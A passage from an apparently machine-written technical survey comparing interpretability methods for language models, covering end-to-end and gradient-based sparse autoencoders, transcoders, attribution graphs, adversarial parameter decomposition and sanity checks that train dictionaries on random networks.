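In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found a real direction that, like $u$ in the earlier worked example, had high variance but little effect on the output. This direction was the first principal component of the activations, and it pointed almost exactly along the unusually large activations that the model produces at the first token of a text.

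The downstream SAE reconstructed this component with a correlation of 0.996 to the original values at the first token, but only 0.262 at all other positions. The local SAE reconstructed it accurately at all positions.

To test whether the lost information mattered, the researchers replaced the component at every position after the first with its value from a different text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest of the 30 leading principal components. The model's activations vary most along this direction, but the component's exact value after the first token hardly affects the predictions.

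Preserving the direction used some of the local SAE's capacity. In one region of the layer 10 map, the local SAE had 593 latents that pointed partly away from this component, while the downstream SAE had 2. This is clear evidence that minimizing squared error can lead an SAE to devote capacity to something the model barely uses. The waste was modest, because 593 latents were only about 2% of the local SAE's active dictionary. It would take many more such directions, or some other cause, to explain the whole gap in loss.

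### The same output by a different path

The main objection to end-to-end training is that many different activations can lead to the same output, so an SAE might find a vector that later layers turn into the right prediction by a route the model doesn't normally take. Braun and colleagues raised this concern themselves and found two pieces of evidence for it.

Plain end-to-end SAEs left the activations at every later layer much further from their original values than local SAEs did, although the final predictions were about equally good. Part of the difference was in length. At layer 6, after the first token, the end-to-end reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the local SAE. This need not harm the predictions, because the model normalises the residual stream before each layer uses it. But later layers add their outputs to the stream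 at roughly their usual size, so those outputs make up a larger share of the sum than in the original model. Correcting for length removed much of the error but left the same overall pattern.

Two plain end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different directions, whereas local SAEs mostly agreed with each other, as did downstream SAEs. If training on the output determined a single set of features, the plain end-to-end SAEs should have agreed too.

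Some of this disagreement could be harmless. Suppose two runs both find a direction $d$ that the model uses, and each adds a different component that later layers ignore. If the two components are perpendicular to $d$ and to each other, and each is as long as $d$, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even though they affect the output identically. KL divergence does not penalise these added components, although squared error would.

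A commenter on *Identifying functionally important features with end to end*, a LessWrong post about the work, tested a version of this idea by checking whether matched latents from different runs were active on the same tokens. They should be if only the decoder directions were free to vary between runs. But the overlap was much lower for end-to-end SAEs than for the other kinds, which suggests that the runs had also grouped tokens differently.

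The features that ordinary SAEs learn also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active were less stable than ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty, the type Braun and colleagues used. In a test on Pythia-160M, *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritize consistent features, reports an average similarity between runs of 0.964 for the most frequent latents and 0.514 for the rarest. Training on the output alone seems to make seed dependence worse.

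### How far the downstream term helps

In later layers, adding the downstream term made the end-to-end SAE's reconstruction errors almost the same as the local SAE's, and made its directions similar from one seed to the next. The downstream SAE also kept nearly all of the gain in sparsity. It is better evidence than the plain end-to-end SAE that ordinary dictionaries miss some directions, because its unfamiliar directions are not just products of a particular random seed.

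However, the term restores stability by reintroducing squared error at one or more later layers, where distances depend on the choice of coordinates just as they do at the SAE's own layer. The residual stream is also a running sum, so an error at the SAE's layer carries over into later layers unless something cancels it. Penalising later errors therefore indirectly pushes the SAE, at least somewhat, to reconstruct its own layer, including parts with little effect on the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage less important features. They used a coefficient of 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but only 0.05 at layer 10, where the SAE dropped the unimportant principal component. A stronger penalty there might have made the SAE keep it.

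Training sparse replacements at many layers at once allows more unfaithful paths, because one replacement can learn to compensate for another's errors. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a "bridging" loss to address this. Activations from the model with sparse replacements are fed into the remaining layers of the original model, or the reverse, and the loss penalises any change in the output. Each replacement then has to work with the original layers as well as with the other replacements.

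None of these terms determines how the SAE divides the information it preserves, so the sparsity penalty can still favour combinations such as "red square". Apollo Research lists end-to-end SAEs among the possible remedies for the four problems it describes, but doubts that the basic version of any public technique solves all of them. End-to-end training is most promising for excluding structure that later layers don't use, and least promising for separating combinations of features that they do use.

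### Adding gradients to the ordinary objective

A less drastic option keeps squared error and adds information about the loss. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic proposed *attribution dictionary learning*. They argued that a feature has two roles, representing something about the input and acting on the output. Ordinary SAEs make only the first role sparse, by encouraging few latents to be active on any given token. The proposed method also aims for few latents to affect the loss on that token.

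Their proposed objective has four terms:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| + \alpha \sum_i |f_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x L)| + \beta\,|(x-\hat{x}) \cdot \nabla_x L|$$

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The third uses gradients to estimate each latent's effect on the model's loss, and penalises the SAE for spreading those effects over many latents. The fourth penalises the estimated effect of the reconstruction error on the model's loss, so an error that changes the loss adds a larger penalty than an equally long error that doesn't.

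The fourth term is a weak constraint by itself because it measures each token's error only along the gradient. Squared error therefore still largely determines what the SAE learns. The researchers briefly tried the objective on a one-layer transformer and thought the features looked about as good as their usual ones, but did not consider this decisive. A one-layer model is also an easy test, because little computation separates its activations from its output.

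Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, left the objective alone and changed how the SAE selects latents. An ordinary SAE of this type keeps the $k$ latents with the highest strengths. Their *Gradient SAE* ranks each latent by

$$f_i \left(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot \nabla_x L|\right)$$

and keeps the top $k$, with $\beta = 100{,}000$. Suppose one latent has strength 3 and a loss slope of 0.00001 along its direction, and another has strength 2 and a slope of 0.00005. Their scores are 6 and 12, so the weaker latent wins the place. Because only selected latents receive training updates, the dictionary gradually shifts towards influential directions.

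On GPT-2 small, Gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs and raised the loss slightly less. The loss comparison may be flawed because Gradient SAEs select latents using a gradient that depends on the true next token, which the model doesn't have when it makes the prediction.

A steering experiment avoids this problem because it uses only the decoder directions. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the output tokens that its direction promotes, pushed activations along that direction, and measured how much probability those tokens gained. The average gain was more than five times as large for Gradient SAEs as for ordinary ones. The strongest latents in both kinds of SAE were about equally strong, and most of the difference came from Gradient SAEs having fewer latents with no effect. Training with gradients seems to have replaced some ineffective directions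 without producing unusually strong ones. Three human raters found latents from the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

Gradient SAEs had more tightly clustered directions than ordinary SAEs, whereas Braun and colleagues' output-trained dictionaries had less clustered ones. Olmo and colleagues suggest that their Gradient SAE places more latents in the regions where the loss is most sensitive. In a small sample, the loss slope was 21% higher along the most clustered Gradient SAE latents than along the most clustered ordinary SAE latents. A cluster of similar directions can therefore reflect distinctions that matter to the output rather than wasted capacity.

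### What a short finetune can fix

If ordinary and output-trained dictionaries were far apart, turning one into the other should take a lot of training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit takes very little. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens, then added KL divergence to the objective for the last 25 million:

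$$L_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac12\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The training code recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant, so the two terms always have equal size. Finetuning closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the loss with the SAE and the original loss. On Gemma 2 2B, the finetuned SAEs with 40, 80 and 160 active latents matched or beat SAEs trained with KL divergence from the start, but those with 20 did worse.

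Other small corrections gave much of the same improvement. Karvonen tried inserting a linear map after the SAE, adapting the language model as Chen and colleagues had done, and restricting the finetune to a rank-2 change in the SAE's weights. The linear map gave about 60% of the full finetune's improvement, and the rank-2 change gave more than half. Combining methods added little, so they were probably all correcting the same error.

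A rank-2 change to the decoder can move each of its 65,000 directions only within one shared plane of a 2,304-dimensional space, so it can't give thousands of latents new and unrelated directions. The rank-2 result therefore means that more than half of the improvement must come from some simple, shared correction. This makes the large gap in loss that Braun and colleagues found weaker evidence of wrong directions than it first appears.

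The two kinds of training may still produce different dictionaries. SAEs trained with KL divergence from the start had similar losses to the finetuned ones but noticeably lower scores on several SAEBench tests, including tests of whether ablating a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. Karvonen suggests that the SAEs trained from the start found fundamentally different features. The tests may give higher scores to features that match human concepts than to those the model uses, so a lower score doesn't prove that an SAE describes the model less well.

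On these tests, the finetune made ReLU SAEs better at separating related attributes, such as a city's country and its language, but worse at removing unwanted correlations from a classifier. SAEs with a fixed number of latents changed less, often in the opposite direction. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the same kind of finetune can also improve the loss when researchers insert transcoders into a model.

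Karvonen also repeated the finetune with KL divergence alone. The loss was virtually the same as with both terms, but squared error was much worse. An SAE can thus reach the same loss with an accurate reconstruction or a poor one, so the output does little to constrain the dictionary. Since including squared error barely changes the loss here, there is a practical case for keeping it to select, from many dictionaries with similar outputs, one that stays close to the model's activations.

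### Equal error and sparsity, different information

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different information.

The proof uses two tokens, with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One SAE returns $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another returns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. Each has a total squared error of 0.25 and uses one latent per token, so the two SAEs have the same squared error and L0. Suppose someone fits a linear readout to identify the first token, with a penalty on large weights. With one choice of penalty, the readout gives that token a score of 0.50 when fitted to the original activations, 0.69 when fitted to the first reconstruction, and 0.50 when fitted to the second. For a readout that identifies the second token, the two SAEs' scores are swapped.

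The paper's proposed SAE therefore adds a term that compares the predictions of readouts fitted to the original and reconstructed activations. For a batch of $n$ activations in the rows of a matrix $X$, the best penalised readout turns any set of target values $y$ into predictions $K_X\,y$, where

$$K_X = X\,(X^{\mathsf T}X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}$$

The new term measures the difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$, averaged over many possible targets. It can't replace squared error, because rotating every activation in the same way leaves $K_X$ unchanged. The model's later layers can't adjust to that rotation, although a readout fitted afterwards can.

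In three pairs of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, the extra term reduced the distortion of these readouts by 10.6% to 11.4% and slightly lowered squared error. So a dictionary existed that distorted the readouts less, but minimizing squared error had put almost no pressure on the ordinary SAE to learn it. About two-thirds of randomly chosen targets became clearly easier to predict accurately, and about a tenth became harder.

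The effect on the model was much smaller. Inserting the new SAEs gave 1% to 3% less KL divergence on ordinary text than inserting the standard ones. Evidently, a new readout can recover information that the existing layers don't use. On the task of identifying which of two people receives something, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAEs. An objective that averages KL divergence over ordinary text could hide the same kind of drop in accuracy, since a dictionary can improve on most tokens while damaging a computation that the model needs on only a few.

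## Do transcoders and weight decompositions come closer?

Training a dictionary on the model's output changes what the dictionary preserves, but it still describes activations. Apollo Research argues that activations alone don't reveal which variables a model computes with, so a description of the computation might do better. Transcoders try to provide one by imitating what a layer does to its input. Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights into parts that the model uses on different inputs.

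### Predicting a layer's output from its input

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a transcoder to imitate an MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

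Here $x$ is the MLP layer's input. Latent $i$ reads the input along $e_i$ and writes to the output along $d_i$. Both $b$ and $c_i$ are fixed offsets.

A transcoder receives only the layer's input, whereas an SAE trained on the layer's output receives the vector it has to reconstruct. Each transcoder latent therefore acts as a rule that adds some $d_i$ to the output if the input has enough of $e_i$. This removes some of the structure that Apollo Research worries about. If the MLP layer doesn't use a direction in its input, the value along that direction helps the transcoder only if it correlates with something the layer does use. An SAE trained on the same input would still lower its error by representing that direction. A transcoder also doesn't reconstruct the neuron activations inside the layer, so its objective excludes patterns among neurons that don't affect the layer's output.

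But the transcoder objective is still a squared error in activation space, measured only one layer ahead. If the MLP layer's output varied along $u$ and $v$ from the earlier worked example, a transcoder would favour the wrong direction, just as an SAE does, and the direction it favoured would also depend on the coordinates of the output.

### How transcoders compared with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders at several levels of sparsity on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced an MLP layer's output with each one's output and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. At equal sparsity, transcoders raised the loss no more than SAEs did, and the gap seemed to widen in larger models. The comparison may favour transcoders, because the researchers chose the learning rate for transcoders and used it for SAEs too.

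Even matching SAEs on loss would be a fairly good result for transcoders, since an SAE has the easier task of compressing and reconstructing its own input. It would suggest that describing the layer's computation adds little loss, but not that transcoders fix the problem of coverage. Dunefsky and colleagues describe them as about as unfaithful to the model as SAEs, judged by loss.

Their study of one circuit in GPT-2 small shows that variance can mislead here too, because a latent can vary a lot on a task and still reduce performance. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to favour two-digit endings above 37. The researchers ranked the latents in a layer 10 transcoder by how much their activations varied across 100 such prompts, then set all but the top few to zero. With fewer than 24 latents, this method preserved the behaviour better than keeping the same number of neurons.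 Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all the year endings about equally.

Transcoders also make circuits easier to trace. On a given token, latent $i$ contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ directly to latent $j$ in a later layer. Since $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same on every input, researchers can compute it once from the weights. With SAEs, a connection that passes through an MLP layer depends on the input.

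*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder latents are essentially neurons from the original layer. If so, those latents match real parts of the model, because the layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. But researchers could then have studied those neurons without training a transcoder.

### Replacing every MLP layer

Following a computation from start to finish requires sparse latents at every layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

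$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error of $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. One latent can thus stand in for a feature that several successive layers would otherwise each have to represent.

Replacing every MLP output with $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ turns the original model into a *replacement model*, which still uses the original attention layers. The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents, and its replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Larger dictionaries matched more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders for each layer.

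This figure is hard to convert into loss. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding easy tokens makes the score lower than on ordinary text, though excluding the model's mistakes may make it higher. The score also measures agreement only on the top token, not on the rest of the distribution. Still, a replacement that disagrees with the original model on half of these tokens has clearly lost a good deal that the original uses. Part of the problem is that the researchers trained the transcoder on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its later layers receive activations altered by earlier errors.

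### What error nodes carry

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors by adding back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's at each layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt.

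The match on the prompt would be exact with any dictionary, however, so it is no evidence that the latents are right. If the transcoder had no latents, the corrections would equal the full MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact.

The researchers draw the corrected computation as an *attribution graph*, with nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the corrections. The correction nodes, called *error nodes*, have edges leading out but none leading in, so the graph shows how the missing part of an MLP output affects later latents and the prediction, but not what produced it. A pruning step typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

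The graphs also leave out effects on where the model attends, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", but the word "National" has minimal influence on that answer in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

The corrected model matches the original only at one point, so it may respond differently to changes in its activations. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one input but diverges from it elsewhere. They therefore perturb activations along a latent's direction and check whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Across prompts, the results were generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

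This is better evidence than the match on the prompt, because a wrong dictionary could fail the test. But it doesn't settle whether the latents are the right units, because a graph built on a composite latent such as "red square" could also correctly predict the effects of a push.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from the observation that a model doesn't need all of its weights on every input. The method looks for parts of the weights such that a few of them are enough to compute the output on any given token. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each weight matrix becomes a sum:

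$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\mathsf T} + \Delta$$

Each *subcomponent* $U_c V_c^{\mathsf T}$ reads its input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. Adding the remainder $\Delta$ to the subcomponents gives the matrix exactly, and training keeps $\Delta$ small.

A separate network looks at the model's activations and predicts the *causal importance* $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The method then replaces $W$ with a masked version:

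$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\mathsf T}, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ stays fully on, while one with $g_c = 0$ can take any strength $r_c$ between 0 and 1. Ideally, the model's output stays the same for every choice of the $r_c$, not only when all the unneeded subcomponents are off.

In principle, this requirement rules out subcomponents for combinations like "red square". Suppose a matrix reads red, blue, square and circle along four perpendicular directions, and we try to split it into four subcomponents, one for each combination of colour and shape. The "red circle" subcomponent would have to read zero on a red square, because otherwise leaving it on would corrupt the output. But a red square plus a blue circle is the same vector as a red circle plus a blue square, so no single direction can respond to red squares and to none of the other three objects.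 An SAE can respond this selectively because its encoder has a threshold, which a subcomponent of a weight matrix lacks. Separate subcomponents for colour and shape do meet the requirement, because the "blue" and "circle" subcomponents read zero on a red square, so turning them on or off doesn't change the output.

The approach also avoids the problem with a thousand animals and fifty attributes. One part of the weights can read "elephant" and another can read "size", each from the whole activation. The parts only have to sum to the original weights, so nothing gets counted twice.

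### Random and adversarial ablation

Checking every combination of strengths is impossible, so the methods sample some of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier method from the same group, draws each $r_c$ at random. It recovered known mechanisms in toy models better than its predecessor and was less sensitive to training settings. On language models, random draws were too lenient a test because they rarely included the combinations that do the most damage.

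*Adversarial Parameter Decomposition* (VPD), from May 2026, therefore also searches for damaging combinations by gradient ascent. Its objective has five terms:

- the KL divergence between the original output and the output under random strengths;
- the same KL divergence under strengths that the adversary picks to make it as large as possible;
- a penalty on the causal importances, so that few parts count as necessary on each token;
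- a further penalty on parts that are necessary on many tokens, which discourages the method from merging unrelated mechanisms into one part;
- a penalty on the size of $\Delta$.

Under these terms, a part counts as necessary only if the model's predictions depend on it, as advocates of output-based measures would want. None of the terms is a squared error between activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever meaningfully used. On average, 205 were necessary per token.

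The loss depends on what happens to the parts that VPD labels unnecessary. These figures all leave out $\Delta$:

| Subcomponents left on | Loss (nats) | Share of pretraining needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

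Switching off the supposedly unnecessary parts gives a loss 0.1 nats higher than leaving them at random strengths, so together they still do something useful. The figures in the last column are hardly comparable with Gao and colleagues' 10% for an SAE in GPT-4, because the two models differ so much in capability. Bushnaq and colleagues do compare them, and see the result as favourable to VPD because it decomposes every layer, whereas that SAE replaced only one activation.

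### Six parts that seem to be enough

One case study shows why the adversary matters. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when all the others are turned off, and found six. Some carry information about gender from "princess", and others respond to the verb "lost". With only these six active, the probability rises to 0.895.

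The six parts are sufficient to produce the word, but they are not the whole mechanism, because they don't suppress other computations that favour different words. When the adversary could choose the strengths of the remaining parts, the word's probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and with those the adversary could lower the probability only to 0.443.

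Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects many published circuits, because researchers often find them by switching off as much of a model as they can without losing the behaviour. One warning sign of the problem is a smaller circuit that performs better than the original model, as this one does.

Removing a single subcomponent from the intact model is a simpler way to test whether the model uses it. One subcomponent in the last attention layer had the largest direct effect on the prediction of "her", and removing it changed the model's top prediction to "his". In another example, the model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046.

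### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP layers at once. At equal sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting active parts. The comparison gave VPD an advantage, because it trains on the model's output, while the transcoders trained on activations.

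The appendices that Goodfire published with the paper report a fairer test, with transcoders trained on KL divergence too. The results depend heavily on whether the transcoders receive the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of transcoders in earlier layers. If each transcoder really imitated its own MLP layer, this choice should make little difference.

| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested otherwise |
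|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5, on activations with earlier errors |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2, on original activations |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99, with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under matching conditions, but most of them fail badly under mismatched ones. They seem to have learned to cancel one another's errors, which is the kind of unfaithful path that Braun and colleagues worried about in end-to-end SAEs. VPD's stability suggests that its parts do this less. However, VPD's training also included a wide variety of partial ablations, which may explain some of that stability.

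VPD seems to avoid the continual splitting of latents in larger dictionaries. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD used about the same number each time, whereas the number of active latents in transcoders grew with dictionary size.

The count of parts in use is better evidence for this than a geometric check, in which 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. VPD's figure could be low because its subcomponents from different runs generally have low similarity, and a subcomponent with no close match can't have several.

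The low similarity is itself a problem. Across random seeds, the best-matching write directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for VPD and 0.44 for per-layer transcoders trained on the output, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained on squared error. Whole VPD subcomponents, compared as matrices, had a similarity of only 0.28, though this was well above the 0.01 for untrained ones. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms, in which case the question of whether a dictionary found "the" model features would have no single answer.

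### Limits and larger models

VPD is only partly robust to its own adversary. With 20 optimisation steps, the adversary could raise the KL divergence to 0.83 nats by altering only parts that VPD had labelled unnecessary. With 320 steps, it reached 40 nats, which completely destroyed the predictions. Perfect robustness may not be the right goal, because an adversary can also exploit accidental interference between circuits that the model doesn't use on a given input. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

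The method also takes a lot of compute. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

In a small editing experiment, the researchers changed the write direction of one subcomponent so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. They had picked this task because it looked easy for VPD. The edit worked, but ordinary finetuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

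In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on single matrices from larger models. They gave a language model four examples on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Gemma 2 2B, VPD scored 0.20, the same as guessing, and Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62. But in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, VPD's subcomponents were about as readable as the latents of ordinary transcoders. VPD needs a lot of tuning for each new model, so its poor score on Gemma may partly reflect the settings used.

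The better method trains a sparse dictionary on activations and uses the same latents to switch parts of the weight matrix on and off. It minimises squared error for both the activations and the matrix's output. It leaves out VPD's ablation losses, which gave mixed or negative results when Cao and colleagues tried them. The objective doesn't include the model's predictions, so the gain in readability came with a return to squared error in activation space. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, so describing activations and describing weights are less distinct than they first seem.

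### Can the parts outnumber the dimensions?

One objection to the whole approach is that it requires the parts to add up to the original weights. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Stochastic Parameter Decomposition argued that this rule prevents the method from finding features in superposition. A commenter on *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, a post about that method's predecessor, accepted the premise, saying that the method should return only one component for a purely linear map, even if it has room for more.

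The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows why. Suppose a matrix passes a two-dimensional activation along unchanged, and the activation stores five features in directions $v_1$ to $v_5$. Five parts can add up to this matrix, because

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \tfrac25\, v_i v_i^{\mathsf T} = I$$

But when only the first feature is present, its own part returns $0.4\,v_1$ and the other four parts have to supply the rest, so all five are needed on every token. Two parts that span the plane can produce the same output as these five, but a description using only those two no longer identifies the five features.

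Now suppose the matrix instead feeds five neurons, each of which reads one $v_i$ and stays off unless the value exceeds 0.31. When only the first feature is present, only the first neuron turns on. The parts that feed the other four can then be on or off without any effect, so the method can find five separate parts in a matrix with two input dimensions.

A reply to the commenter, apparently from one of the researchers, made the same distinction. The method should split a matrix into many parts if a nonlinearity treats the features differently, and should leave it whole if the model applies one linear map to all of them. On this view, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, but a network can't have more circuits than weights, so the rule that the parts must add up to the original weights doesn't exclude any real circuits. This fits the earlier definition of a model feature,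 which depends on use rather than storage.

The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that the method might fail to split up any MLP layer's output matrix, because these matrices write to the residual stream, which has a direct path to the logits with no further neurons in between. The reply was that networks probably use the output matrix mostly as one global map, because writing each circuit's result separately would add too much noise. Neither side had evidence from a language model, and the replier agreed that the toy model was a poorer test than the researchers had hoped, because it turned out not to compute in superposition.

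VPD's results offer a little evidence. In the second of the model's four layers, VPD used 848 subcomponents, with 386 in the attention matrices and 462 in the two MLP matrices. The MLP count is smaller than the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so VPD found no overcomplete set of directions there. It used about 3,500 or more subcomponents in each of the first and last layers, enough that such sets could exist in those layers. We can't tell from these counts whether the second layer performs few separate computations or whether VPD merged some of them.

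## Do readable features change what the model does?

Unlike VPD and end-to-end SAEs, most dictionaries don't use the model's output in training. Researchers usually judge them by how accurately they reconstruct activations and how easily people can read their latents. The usual readability score measures how well a language model, given a short explanation of a latent, can predict when that latent is active. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that this score mixes the quality of the explanation with the readability of the latent.

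The score also depends only on when a latent is active, not on its decoder direction or its effect on later layers. A latent can therefore score well by being active when the text contains a concept, without influencing any related output. Experiments are needed to test whether latents that score well also influence related outputs.

### Readable latents in random networks

If dictionaries pick up patterns in text whether or not the model uses them, an SAE should find some readable latents even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on copies with random weights. Some copies were entirely random, while others kept the trained embeddings, the vectors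 that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

In the largest model, readability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Explained variance was similar in many settings. The loss isn't useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

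Random weights may preserve sparse structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse strengths but new directions. An SAE could find those directions even though training didn't create them. Real layers are also nonlinear, but when Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random MLP, the outputs were somewhat easier to describe sparsely than the inputs. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

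Defenders of SAEs replied in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which began by comparing the result to a dead salmon study that cast doubt on brain scanning. One commenter blamed the scoring method and offered to bet that latents from random networks would look much worse on inspection. Another pointed out that many of these latents respond to a single token. Such latents score well because "active on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to predict from. The published examples from random networks include latents for "trainers", "papers" and "small".

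The discussion also cited a 2023 check in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents that each responded to a single token, and could not make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

Heap and colleagues' data support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. The average score does not show this difference. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs fail to capture what trained models learn.

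They also cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are both rare and closely tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Finding a latent only in trained models would show that training shaped it, but showing that later layers use it would still take an intervention.

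### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, together with three handicapped versions:

- a *frozen decoder*, whose directions stayed at their random starting values;
- a *soft-frozen decoder*, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values;
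- a *frozen encoder*, where training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

If the usual scores were good evidence of meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should have beaten all three easily. The soft-frozen version came close on every score:

| Score | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
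| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, researchers learn, for example, which latent activations to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, though. A direction at the limit of its allowed range has the form

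$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,w$$

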